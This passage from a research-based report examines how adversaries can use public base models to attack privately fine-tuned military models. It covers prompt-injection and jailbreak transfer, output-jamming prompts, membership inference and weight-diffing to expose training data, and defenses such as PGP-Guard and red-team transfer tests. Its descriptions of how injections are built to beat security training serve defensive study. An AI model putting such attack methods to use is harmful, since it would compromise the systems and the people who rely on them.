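The developer can then train the model further on the injections the audit finds. When Yang and colleagues did this to the SecAlign version of Llama 3 with injections from their own audit, the success rate of a new audit fell from 100% to 50% on 20 inputs. Training on injections from ordinary GCG lowered it only to 85%. The training and the test used the same planted instruction, so the protection may not extend to other instructions.

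### Substitutes for the missing checkpoints

An adversary who stole the finished model, perhaps on a captured laptop, could partly reconstruct the missing checkpoints. Yang and colleagues blended the weights of the undefended Llama 3 with those of its SecAlign version in small steps and attacked the blends in order. This worked on 18 of 20 inputs, about as well as with real checkpoints. Ordinary GCG had a success rate of only 6% to 12% on the defended weights alone, so access to the public base made the stolen weights much more useful for this kind of attack.

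An adversary who has the finished weights doesn't need the base, though. In *May I have your Attention?*, Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) used a different attack on the defended weights and succeeded 57% of the time against SecAlign on Llama 3 and 75% on Mistral.

An adversary could train a stand-in for the target model without stealing anything. SecAlign's code is public, so anyone can apply it to a public base and save every checkpoint. Yang and colleagues built a universal injection on their own SecAlign version of Llama 3 8B. The same injection worked 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a published model made from Llama 3.1 8B with a newer version of the defense. An injection built with ordinary GCG on the same stand-in never worked, and neither did injections built on Mistral or Qwen stand-ins.

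The attacker in this test built the injection without using the target's weights or answers, much like an outsider facing a closed network. The result suggests that security training may protect a derivative less if the agency follows a public recipe and the adversary can guess the base model. An agency could make the adversary's stand-in model less accurate by adding private examples to its own security training.

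The target was easier to imitate than a military model would be, because it was a released chat model with a known defense added and hadn't been fine-tuned on an agency's private documents. The planted instruction was again meant to make the model output a single word. Getting an agent to change the right entry in a database would be harder.

None of the studies by Yang et al., Hofer et al., Li et al. and Pandya et al. reports the direct test, which is to build an injection on a public base model and try it on a derivative fine-tuned for ordinary work. Tan et al. ran that test for jailbreaks, and their best method transferred at rates of 63% to 89%. Those rates can't be assumed to hold for injections, because an injection has to compete with a user's request and, in an agent, produce a working tool call.

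### Inputs that force very long answers

An adversary might also want to jam an assistant rather than mislead its users, for example with prompts like those in *ThinkTrap*, which force very long outputs. Finding these prompts doesn't require the weights, because the search uses only the length of the model's answers as feedback.

In one experiment, the researchers sent ten such prompts a minute to an 8-billion-parameter model on a server with four older graphics cards. Each early prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, and the server ran out of memory after about 80 prompts. Limiting answers to 256 tokens didn't prevent the slowdown. A 128-token limit prevented it but is too short for many summaries. Making long requests take turns with others kept a larger server running but slowed legitimate long answers.

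A field laptop has less computing power to spare than these servers. However, the attacker in these tests typed the prompts as a user. The study didn't test whether the same text would work inside a long document that someone else asked the model to summarize.

The transfer results limit any general claim that derived models inherit their weaknesses from their base models. The researchers built their prompts on a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on outputs from its R1 reasoning model. The answers stayed under 800 tokens on four other Llama models, but often ran past 4,096 tokens on R1 itself and on Qwen models fine-tuned on the same DeepSeek data.

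This is weak evidence about shared weights, though, because the other Llama models had 70 billion or 405 billion parameters, so they couldn't share weights with the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers didn't report trying the prompts on the Llama 8B model that DeepSeek started from, which would have been the useful comparison. A separate search found prompts that made Llama 3.2 produce very long answers, although that model doesn't reason at length before answering. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed which prompts work without creating the weakness.

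The results show why studying the base may not reveal every weakness. If fine-tuning gives a model a new behavior, such as reasoning at length, some attacks on that behavior may not work on the base at all. An agency that used private data to teach its model to reason could keep those weaknesses hidden from outsiders. EdgeRunner 20B would get less of this protection because its public base, gpt-oss-20b, already reasons before answering. An attacker could search the base for prompts that exploit this reasoning, but *ThinkTrap* didn't test gpt-oss or any model fine-tuned from it.

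## What the base weights reveal about private fine-tuning

An agency's fine-tuning data may be a bigger secret than the model itself. If the data includes intelligence reports, an adversary would want to know which ones, or at least what they are about. An adversary who has output from the fine-tuned model, or a copy of its weights, can compare it with the public base model to see what the private training changed. The base weights alone can't reveal anything about the data, because the developer published them before the agency did any training.

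| What the adversary has besides the base | What they may learn about the private data |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| The derivative's written answers | Sometimes the general topic |
| Its probabilities or scores for each token | Whether a text they already hold was probably in the data, and words linked to its topics |
| Its weights | All of the above, and which public texts would have a similar training effect |

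### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The attacker must already have the text, so the test can confirm a suspicion but can't produce a document the attacker has never seen. A foreign service could use it to check whether a report it had stolen or planted ended up in an agency's training data.

Training on a text makes that text more probable, so the simplest test measures how probable the model finds it. But any model finds a common phrase probable, whether or not the agency trained on it. The base corrects for this because it shows how probable the text was before the private training. A simple score is the average change per token:

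$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p_{\text{derivative}}(x_t)-\log p_{\text{base}}(x_t)\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is one of the text's $T$ tokens, and each probability is conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose an agency fine-tuned a model on aircraft inspection reports. The probabilities in this example are invented, and each is a typical value for a single token.

| Text | Base | Derivative | Score |
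|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety notice, not in the data | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Inspection report, not in the data | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Inspection report, in the data | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The derivative assigns the safety notice the highest probability, so its probabilities alone would wrongly suggest that the notice was in the fine-tuning data. Comparing them with the base model's probabilities identifies the right report. The other report's score also rose, because the model learned how inspection reports are usually written. With real texts, the scores of texts in the data overlap with those of texts outside it, so any cutoff will wrongly flag some outside texts. A test's false-positive rate is the share of outside texts that it flags.

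*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) improves on the simple score by looking only at tokens that the derivative fails to predict. Training changes little where a model already predicts the right token confidently, but training on that exact text still raises the right token's probability where the model predicts the wrong one. The test adds up the increases in log-probability at these positions and divides the total by the sum of the decreases. If the increases total 1.3 and the decreases total 0.3, the score is about 4.3.

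The table shows the share of training passages the test identified in three models fine-tuned on news articles, at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1%. The training data included 10,000 passages, and another 10,000 were held out for comparison. Random guessing would identify 1% of the training passages at the first rate and 0.1% at the second.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Found at 1% false positives | Found at 0.1% false positives |
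|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Full | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | LoRA | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | LoRA | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Full | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LoRA | 17.6% | 4.3% |

LoRA made the training data much harder to detect than full fine-tuning did. For the two larger models, however, the researchers used the same learning rate with both methods, 100 times the highest rate EdgeRunner AI recommends for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning at that rate may have changed the models more than usual, so the difference between the methods could be smaller in practice.

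Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, many of the flagged texts can be wrong when few of the candidates were in the training data. If an adversary tested 10,000 documents and the agency had trained on 100 of them, the test would correctly flag about 18 documents and wrongly flag 99 against the LoRA version of Llama 2. Against the fully fine-tuned version, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag another 99. At the stricter setting, it would correctly flag about 98 and wrongly flag 10 for the same model.

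### How well the test would work on an agency's data

The results depend heavily on the kind of text. With a 1% false positive rate on LoRA versions of Llama 2 7B, the test found 46.7% of short news items but only 9.4% of Wikipedia passages. It did worst on emails from the energy company Enron, the test data most like an organization's internal correspondence. Across four models, it found between 1.7% and 3.4% of these emails, not much better than guessing.

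Many studies report the area under the curve (AUC), a measure that makes the test look stronger. AUC is the chance that the test scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One of the Enron models had an AUC of 0.886, but the test found only 3.3% of its training emails at a 1% false positive rate. The 3.3% figure matters more to an adversary who needs to be sure about a single document.

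More training data makes each text harder to detect. When Ilić and colleagues increased a LoRA model's training set from 10,000 to 250,000 passages, the AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.724. More passes through the data make the texts easier to detect, and on GPT-2 XL the share of training passages found rose from 54% after one pass to 90% after three.

EdgeRunner 20B's large training set would make the test harder, but its ten passes through the data would make it easier. Its training records are machine-written questions and answers, so an adversary with the original manual would not have the exact training text. Nobody has shown how well these tests work in that situation.

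Having the right base helps. With GPT-2 XL as the target, the researchers got an AUC of 0.895 when they compared it with its own base and 0.789 with a smaller relative. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, also found that the base was generally a better reference than two kinds of specially trained substitute. For Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical exam questions, using the base as the reference raised the AUC of their best test from 0.689 to 0.775. They reported AUC, so it is unclear how many training texts their tests would find at a low false-positive rate.

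A public base also saves the attacker work. Fu, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, warned that earlier tests with a reference model relied on data closely resembling the private training set. They had the target model write such data, then trained a reference model on it. The test by Ilić and colleagues requires no training and runs each text once through each model, while the older method takes about 42 runs.

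These results apply to fine-tuning data, not to the much larger set of data used to pre-train the base model. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known membership inference attacks on pre-training data, and its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Fine-tuning data is easier to detect because there is less of it and the model often sees it several times.

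All the tests that use the base need more than the derivative's written answers. The one by Ilić and colleagues needs the probability of every token in a text the attacker supplies, and whether each token was the model's first choice. Ran and colleagues assumed the attacker had the derivative's weights, and they note that the commercial services they checked don't return the internal values such tests need. An insider using an ordinary chat window on a closed network therefore couldn't run these tests unless the software displayed or logged token probabilities.

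Agencies can reduce the risk during training with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the trainable parts at each step. When Ran and colleagues switched off 95% of them, the best test's AUC fell by up to 0.154 and the model's performance hardly changed, but access to the base weights still made the tests stronger.

### Learning the topic from output scores

An adversary who has no candidate document can still try to find out what subject the derivative was trained on. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run ordinary web text through the base and the derivative and record the score each gives every possible next token. They subtract the base's scores from the derivative's and count which tokens' scores rise most often. A model fine-tuned on cake baking, for example, gives "cake" a higher score than the base does, even in text about something else.

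This method works without the derivative's weights, but it requires the derivative's scores for every token in the vocabulary, which a chat window doesn't show. The researchers recommend using 1,000 text samples and only the first 30 tokens of each.

Their hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI training systems score answers, and then to hide those beliefs. The method found words related to at least a third of them. One was "chocolate", from a belief that recipes score better if they include chocolate. The researchers testing the method could match the word to the belief because they had the list of beliefs, but an outsider would have to work out why "chocolate" was near the top of the method's word list.

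For a military model, a list like this might contain the name of a weapon or a place, but it would not show what the training documents said about it. The name alone could still be valuable if the agency was hiding its interest in the subject.

### Comparing the weights

An adversary who has the derivative's weights $\theta_1$ can subtract the base's weights $\theta_0$ from them. The difference $\Delta=\theta_1-\theta_0$ is the total effect of the private training. With LoRA, the adversary may not need to subtract, because some systems store the small added matrices in a separate file.

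*ZipLLM* (2025) subtracted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B from those of three models fine-tuned from it and found only minor differences. Subtracting the same weights from Mistral models left much larger differences. Someone with a stolen model could compare it with public base models in this way to confirm which one it came from.

The difference between the base and fine-tuned weights is a long list of numbers. In *TopoTuner* (2026), full fine-tuning on school mathematics problems changed 15% to 31% of the weights in each of three models by more than one millionth, which was over a billion weights per model. These numbers can't be read as text, so researchers study what the difference does when the model runs.

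In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of unrelated web text through a base model and its fine-tuned derivative. They recorded the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample and averaged the differences between the two models. They translated this average difference into related words. When they added it to the derivative's activations during text generation, the derivative produced text resembling its fine-tuning data.

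They gave these activation results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to both the base and the derivative. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Details were harder to recover. For 30% of the models, the agent with the activation results earned one of the top two grades, which required specific knowledge of the training. One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. The agent recognized technical cooking instruction with a scientific tone, but it earned only a middle grade.

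The method works best when all the training data is about one subject. The traces became much weaker when the researchers mixed in general web text. With equal amounts of each, the agent on average identified no more than the broad topic. Broad training of the kind used to make chatbots left little or no trace. A model trained on all kinds of military documents might therefore reveal only that it is a military model, which its vendor has probably announced. A model trained on a single country's radar systems would be more exposed.

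Mixing in general text isn't a dependable defense, though. Kocher and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to twice as much general text as fine-tuning data, and their method found more relevant words than the older method at every ratio.

### Substitute data and recovered text

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, looked for public documents that could stand in for the private fine-tuning data. They calculated how training on each public document would change the base model's weights, then picked a set whose combined effect would move those weights toward the fine-tuned model's.

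In one test, the private data was a set of news articles for training a model to sort news by subject, and the public documents came from Wikipedia. A model trained on the selected passages was right 80% of the time, compared with 66% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the private data. In another test, with Llama 3.2 models, training on the selected text again produced much better models than training on random text. But the selected text was hardly any closer than the random text to the private data in vocabulary or meaning, so text can have a similar effect on a model without having similar content.

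An adversary who already has the derivative gains little by training an imitation. The method could do more harm if the adversary had a large stolen archive that included some of the private documents, because it might help narrow down which documents the agency had used. When Morris and colleagues added real training texts to the public pool, the selected set became more like the private data as the share of those texts grew. The experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters and assumed that the attacker knew some of the training settings.

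None of these comparisons recovered private documents word for word. Minder and colleagues came closest, but they measured whether the generated text was similar in meaning, not whether it repeated exact sentences. Language models can, however, reproduce training text exactly. Ilić and colleagues cite 2021 research that extracted passages from GPT-2 by generating a lot of text and using a membership test to pick out the parts that were likely memorized. They suggest that their own test would pick out those parts better, but they didn't try it.

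### When a device is captured

A model on a laptop is easier to steal than one on a guarded server because it travels with the laptop. FitzGerald and colleagues explain that the military still wants portable models because an enemy can destroy a data center or cut the connection to it, and because classified work can't use public networks. EdgeRunner AI's software runs on hardware as small as a mobile phone.

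Capturing such a device could give an adversary the fine-tuned weights, and with them full white-box access. They could practice attacks on the actual model instead of its base, and run every comparison described here. The device might also hold the system prompt and filters. Other units probably carry the same model, so one lost laptop could help an adversary attack all of them.

Encrypting the storage protects the weights on a device that is switched off, provided the adversary can't get the key. But the processor needs unencrypted weights to run the model, so a laptop seized while running may have them in its memory. A soldier may also give up the password under pressure.

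A security chip can store the encryption key and lock it after too many wrong guesses or if someone has altered the startup software. Some processors also keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs. These measures make theft slower and more expensive, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated several such designs. A foreign service that captures a device can spend months on it in a laboratory. Erasing the device remotely works only if it connects to a network, and these systems are meant to work without one.

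An adversary with an unlocked device has black-box access to the model even if the weights stay protected, so the software should not reveal token probabilities. Any documents stored on the device would probably be more useful to the adversary than traces of the training data.

After losing a device, the agency can install a different model on its other devices, but it can't remove anything from the captured copy. If the adversary extracts the weights, it can try to recover the private data from them with any better method that researchers develop later. Agencies can limit the damage by keeping their most sensitive documents out of the training data for portable models.

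## Defenses that weaken the link between base and derivative

Keeping a derivative's weights secret doesn't stop an attacker from developing attacks using its public base, so an agency needs other defenses. It can screen the model's inputs, add standing instructions, change the fine-tuning data, train the model to process harmful requests differently, or alter the starting weights for fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues tested all of these against their guided jailbreak attack. The table gives the transfer success rate (TSR), the share of prompts that worked on both the base and the derivative.

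| Defense | What it changes | Llama 3 8B derivatives | Average over eight bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Perplexity filter | Input | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| In-context defense | Instructions | 74.0% | 70.1% |
| Self-reminder | Instructions | 73.6% | 69.6% |
| Safety examples | Fine-tuning data | 68.0% | 64.9% |
| Intent-aware training | Fine-tuning data | 60.6% | 59.7% |
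| Circuit breakers | Internal representations | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| PGP-Guard | Starting weights | 28.0% | 26.1% |

Only PGP-Guard, the researchers' own defense, brought the rate below half. It is also the hardest result to explain.

### Filters and instructions

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable. The researchers set the limit at 150, which a text reaches when its tokens have an average probability of about 1 in 150. The filter made no difference for any of the eight bases, because the guided method produces readable prompts that stay under the limit. The filter should work better against the gibberish that Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) usually produces. A stricter limit might catch more readable prompts but could also block legitimate military text full of acronyms and map coordinates.

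Defenders might also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates whether small models can screen prompts for a large one. If a jailbreak for the large model also works on a small one, the small model's unsafe answer could serve as a warning. In one of the study's examples, a prompt built for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 also worked on a 125-million-parameter model. Such a screen would probably miss an injection that tells the model to leave a paragraph out of a summary, because the small model's answer would look harmless.

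The two instruction defenses add text to the model's input. In-context defense adds examples of harmful requests followed by refusals, and self-reminder adds a system prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. Both take almost no work to set up. They lowered the TSR by about 20 percentage points on derivatives of Qwen2.5 7B, but never by more than about eight points on derivatives of the other seven bases.

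### Fine-tuning data and internal representations

The safety-example defense added 1,000 harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the fine-tuning data. Intent-aware training used 1,000 examples that teach the model to consider what the user is trying to do. It worked better than the safety examples on all eight base models, but the attack still succeeded 47% to 72% of the time.

To add circuit breakers, the developer trains a small LoRA adapter to disrupt the activations that accompany harmful answers, so that the model can't finish such an answer even after a jailbreak gets past its refusals. On average, circuit breakers did slightly better than intent-aware training, though not on Llama 3 8B.

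All three defenses teach the model which requests to refuse or which content to avoid, so they would be a poor fit for an agency that wanted fewer refusals, as the buyers of Defense Llama did. They also target jailbreaks, whereas the training methods StruQ and SecAlign teach a model to ignore planted instructions.

The attacker in these tests didn't adapt to the defenses. A real attacker could add the same published safety examples to the practice models, or apply circuit breakers to them, and then search for prompts that still work. The measured reductions may therefore be larger than an agency would get against a well-prepared attacker.

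### How PGP-Guard works

With PGP-Guard, the agency changes the base model's weights before fine-tuning, using a secret set of random numbers as a key. The changes cancel out, so the altered base should give exactly the same answers as the public one. The agency then fine-tunes the altered base as usual. The attacker has only the public base and doesn't know the key.

The method has two steps. The first reorders the hidden units in each layer's feed-forward block, the part that processes each token separately. Suppose a block has three hidden units and receives the number 4. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies that value by its outgoing weight. The block then adds the three results.

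| Unit | Incoming weight | Value for input 4 | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The output is 14. If the agency stores the units in the order C, A, B and moves each unit's weights with it, the sum becomes 6 + 8 + 0, which is still 14. In matrix form, with $P$ as the reordering, the new weights are

$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^{\mathsf T}$$

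The second step rescales weights in the attention blocks, which determine how much each earlier token affects the current one. Attention multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys. PGP-Guard multiplies each query by a random factor and divides the matching key by the same factor. A query of 2 and a key of 3 might become 20 and 0.3, but their product is still 6. The method does the same with the value and output weight matrices.

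Both steps come from *Disrupting Model Merging* by Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), two of whom also worked on PGP-Guard. They wanted to stop people from merging a published model with another. Merging combines two models' weights position by position, so rearranging one model's weights ruins the result. In one test with image classifiers, the merged models' accuracy fell from 84% to 7%.

A defense's success against merging is little evidence that it also stops jailbreaks. A prompt works or fails according to what the whole model computes, wherever the weights are stored, so two models with very different weights can share every weakness. *Model Unmerging* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an image model's query and key weights moved from their public values. Ordinary fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.3, while the merging defense moved them by 20.1 without changing the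 model's answers.

### Why reordering alone should not help

The following argument is an inference from the published equations and from work on optimizers. Tan and colleagues did not make or test it.

Before fine-tuning, the altered base has the same weaknesses as the public base, because it produces the same output for every input. The activations that the guided attack uses are also the same, since each layer passes the same numbers to the next. PGP-Guard can therefore help only if it changes what happens during fine-tuning.

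Reordering shouldn't do that. In the example, if the correct output is 13, the block's answer of 14 is too high by 1. If training adjusts only the outgoing weights, each one changes in proportion to its unit's value. With a learning rate of 0.01, A's weight falls from 1 to 0.92, C's falls from 3 to 2.98, and B's stays at 4. These changes are the same whether the order is A, B, C or C, A, B, so the new output is 13.32 in both cases, and the two networks will stay identical at every later step.

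This holds for the optimizers that developers normally use. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves it for stochastic gradient descent on simple networks and states that it extends to Adam, a very common choice for language models. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves it for Adam. An optimizer learned by a neural network might behave differently, but few developers use one.

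Reordering can cause tiny rounding differences because a computer may add the same numbers in a different order. Chang and colleagues found that such differences could change the course of training from scratch, but they are unlikely to matter as much in a short fine-tuning run. The derivatives that Tan and colleagues trained on five different datasets must have differed far more than that, and the guided attack worked on all of them.

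Reordering would be even less likely to help with the team's LoRA setup, which trains additions only to attention matrices. The feed-forward blocks stay frozen, so a reordered block would do exactly what it did before.

### Whether scaling explains the result

Scaling can change how a model learns. In its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the weight's size. With a learning rate of 0.01, a query of 2 and a key of 3 could become 2.01 and 3.01, which raises their product from 6 to about 6.05. If the query is first multiplied by 10 and the key divided by 10, the same step would turn 20 and 0.3 into 20.01 and 0.31, raising the product to about 6.20, an increase four times as large. With a scaling factor of 2, the increase would be only about 10% larger than without scaling, so the effect depends heavily on how extreme the random factors are.

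Scaling might therefore push the derivative further from its base and weaken the attack. But two of the team's findings don't fit this explanation well. When they varied the learning rate for ordinary derivatives of Llama 2 7B, which also changes how far each step moves the model, the TSR hardly changed. And prompts built on the public version of a PGP-Guard derivative's own base worked on an average of 26% of requests, while prompts built on an unrelated base often worked on more than 60%. A model that starts out behaving exactly like its base should be easier to attack from that base than from an unrelated one.

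The defense may also have changed the base's behavior by accident. Llama models encode word order by rotating pairs of query and key numbers. The rotation mixes the two numbers in each pair, so if they have different scaling factors, the factors no longer cancel. The published equations leave this rotation out. If the team's code did not account for it, the altered base would have produced different outputs from the public one, and fine-tuning would have had to correct the difference.

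The researchers' checks on ordinary performance suggest that any damage from PGP-Guard was small by the end of training. On school mathematics problems, derivatives of Llama 2 7B scored 28.3% without PGP-Guard and 29.3% with it. The share of valid code fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one programming dataset and from 100% to 96.1% on another. The researchers consider these differences minor.

Tan and colleagues could settle part of the question by running their jailbreak prompts on the altered Llama 3 8B before any fine-tuning. The prompts worked on 96% of requests against the public version, so they should work equally well on the altered one, apart from rounding. If they didn't, the transformation would be changing the model's behavior. The team reports results only for the reordering and scaling together, but fine-tuning one copy with only the reordering and another with only the scaling would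 show which step matters.

### Attacks on PGP-Guard

The study tests one adaptive attack on PGP-Guard. The attacker guesses a random key, applies it to the public base, fine-tunes practice models from the result and uses them to build prompts. The best of ten guesses gave a TSR of 29.9%, averaged over three bases and five datasets, compared with about 25% for the ordinary attack on the same three bases. Each guess took about 12 hours of GPU time.

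Guessing is a weak attack on a key with so many possible values. An attacker could instead train practice models under several keys and look for prompts that work on all of them. Such prompts wouldn't depend on any one key, so they might also work on the agency's model. The study does not report testing this attack.

An attacker who has the protected weights can mostly undo the transformation by comparing them with the public base. When Wei and colleagues tried this with their image classifiers, the merged models' accuracy recovered from 7% to 80%. Randomly setting a tenth of the protected weights to zero limited the recovery to 64% and lowered the protected model's own accuracy by about one percentage point. This hardly matters for jailbreaks, since someone with the derivative's weights can attack them directly. But it means PGP-Guard would stop helping once an adversary extracted the weights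 from a captured laptop.

PGP-Guard requires few resources and seems to do little harm, so an agency could reasonably try it. The agency shouldn't rely on it until another team reproduces and explains the result.

### Starting from different weights

The surest way to break the link is to train a model from random weights, as Zhang and colleagues did in a test with handwritten digits. This normally lowers accuracy, because the model starts without what the public one learned.

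*Renofeation* (2020) describes a compromise for image models. The method trains a new network from random weights while teaching it to imitate a noisy version of the public model's features. The researchers report accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning and much better resistance to attacks built on the public model.

A comparable approach for a chatbot would require training billions of weights from scratch, which few agencies or contractors could afford for one system. The new model might also share some weaknesses with the model it imitated, as happened in Angell and colleagues' experiment.

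### Concealing the base

An agency can also try to keep the name of its base secret, which would hinder GCG more than the guided method. But an attacker can prepare for several bases at once. On Llama 2 7B, the guided method took about three minutes per prompt, compared with about ten for GCG. The guided method would therefore need about 20 hours to produce 100 prompts for each of four candidate bases. Larger models would take longer, but a state could easily pay for the computing time. The attacker may not have to train practice models, because Hugging Face already has many derivatives of popular bases.

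Concealing the base model hinders attackers more when they have few chances to deliver an attack. An attacker who can plant only one document must either guess the base or use a weaker prompt that works on several. With dozens of documents, the attacker can target different bases.

An agency also cannot conceal the base model once a vendor has named it, as Scale AI and EdgeRunner AI did. Before the first press release, the agency would have to require both the vendor and the public model's developer to keep the base secret.

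Someone who can query a system may be able to identify its base model even if nobody has announced it. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that a fine-tuned model's answers often remain statistically close to its parent's. Its test compares the two models using only queries, and the researchers report fairly accurate results on public models. Tan and colleagues cite work in which such tests were more than 90% accurate.

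Newer methods use the base model's weights to choose more revealing test questions. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) considers a tester with full access to the suspected base but only to the other model's written answers. *Stemma* (2026) assumes similar access, and also that nobody has set up the deployed model to detect the test questions or change its replies to them. An agency could try to add a filter that does this, but the filter would have to recognize questions it had never seen.

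All these methods need answers from the agency's system, so hiding the base is most useful when nobody has announced it and few people can reach the system. PGP-Guard would not help hide the base from these methods, because it is meant to leave the model's behavior unchanged.

### A transfer test before deployment

An agency can test how exposed its model is, because it has both the base and the derivative. A red team, a group hired to act as the attacker, could build attacks with full access to the base and none to the derivative. The agency would then try those attacks on the derivative.

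The inputs should match an adversary's goals. For an analyst's assistant, they might include documents with a hidden instruction to omit an item from a summary, and jailbreaks for the few things the agency still wants the model to refuse. The agency should also try every request without an attack. If the derivative already complies, fine-tuning has removed the refusal and no jailbreak is needed.

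The red team should then spend equal effort attacking an unrelated base of similar size and quality. Without this comparison, the agency couldn't tell whether the derivative had inherited a weakness from its base or had one that most language models share. For each base, testers should count only the inputs that worked on that base, then measure how many also work on the derivative.

| Attacks from its own base | Attacks from an unrelated base | Likely meaning |
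|---|---|---|
| Often work | Rarely work | The derivative inherited weaknesses from its base |
| Often work | Often work | The weaknesses are common to many models |
| Rarely work | Rarely work | These attacks don't transfer, though better ones might |
| Rarely work | Often work | Something is wrong with the test, or a defense covers only attacks built on its own base |

If the weaknesses come from the base, the agency has good reason to choose a different base, conceal which one it used, or train the model further on the attacks that worked. If attacks developed on other models also work, changing or hiding the base will achieve little, and the agency should concentrate on filters, security training and limits on what the model is allowed to do.

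When few attacks from either source work, the agency should find out how hard the red team tried. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that well-known methods omitted from earlier evaluations raised attack success rates against protected open-weight models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The red team should therefore know which defenses the agency uses and have time to work around them.

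PGP-Guard may produce the last outcome in the table, unlikely as it sounds. Prompts from a protected derivative's own base worked about a quarter of the time, and nobody has reported trying prompts from other bases on the same derivative. If those worked more often, PGP-Guard would be reducing attacks from the derivative's own base without fixing the underlying weakness.

Small tests can mislead. The agency would need about 400 inputs from each base to reliably distinguish a 40% success rate from a 50% one. It should test the derivative alone first, then the complete system with its filters, system prompt and tools. If an attack works on the derivative but fails on the complete system, the agency is relying on those additions to stop it, and should repeat the test whenever it changes one of them.

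The agency should also limit what a successful attack can do, whatever the test shows. If an assistant has read-only access to a database of warehouse locations, a planted instruction can't make it change them. The assistant could still leave a warehouse out of a summary, so an analyst should check the original document before anyone acts on the answer.

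## Public, closed and government-only models compared

To avoid using a base model that its adversaries also have, an agency could rent a closed model from a company such as OpenAI or train one that only the government uses. It would give up some control by renting, while training its own model would cost a great deal of money. Either option may provide less security than the agency expects.

### What an adversary gets in each case

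The table compares four kinds of model, assuming that the agency runs each one on a closed network.

| Model | What an adversary holds | What they can query | Who can patch it | What a theft would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model used as released | The exact weights | Their own copy, without limit | The agency or any contractor | The system prompt, filters and stored documents |
| Private derivative of an open model | The base weights | Their own copy of the base | The agency or its contractor | The exact weights and traces of the private data |
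| Closed commercial model | No weights | The version sold to the public | Only the company | The exact weights, which other customers may also rely on |
| Government-only model | No weights | Nothing | The agency or its contractor | The exact weights and traces of the private data |

A foreign intelligence service can open an account under a false name and test its attacks on the public version of a closed commercial model, although the company can see what it sends. If the company has trained a separate version for the government, the public version is still similar to the target, but the service can only query it and cannot examine its internals.

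An outsider attacking a government-only model has to practice on unrelated models. Judging by Tan and colleagues' tests, that would hinder Greedy Coordinate Gradient much more than their guided method. A secret model trained on much the same web text as other models would probably share some of their weaknesses.

A government-only model would also be expensive. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the industry leaders' spending on their most advanced models at tens of billions of dollars. A government that spent much less would probably get a weaker model, and it would have to do all the security training itself. None of the US systems described earlier is built on such a model.

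Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggested in a July 2026 post on the company's position on open weights that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its military and security services. US agencies would have no weights to download, whereas they can study the public base of ChatBIT.

### The case for open weights

An agency that has a model's weights can keep using the model whatever happens to the vendor or the network connection. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time.

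The Pentagon's break with Anthropic had a similar effect. Claude was one of the few models available on classified networks when the department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which effectively cut off the company's systems, according to TechSpot. A dispute with Meta or Nvidia would not disable Llama or Nemotron on a server the military controls.

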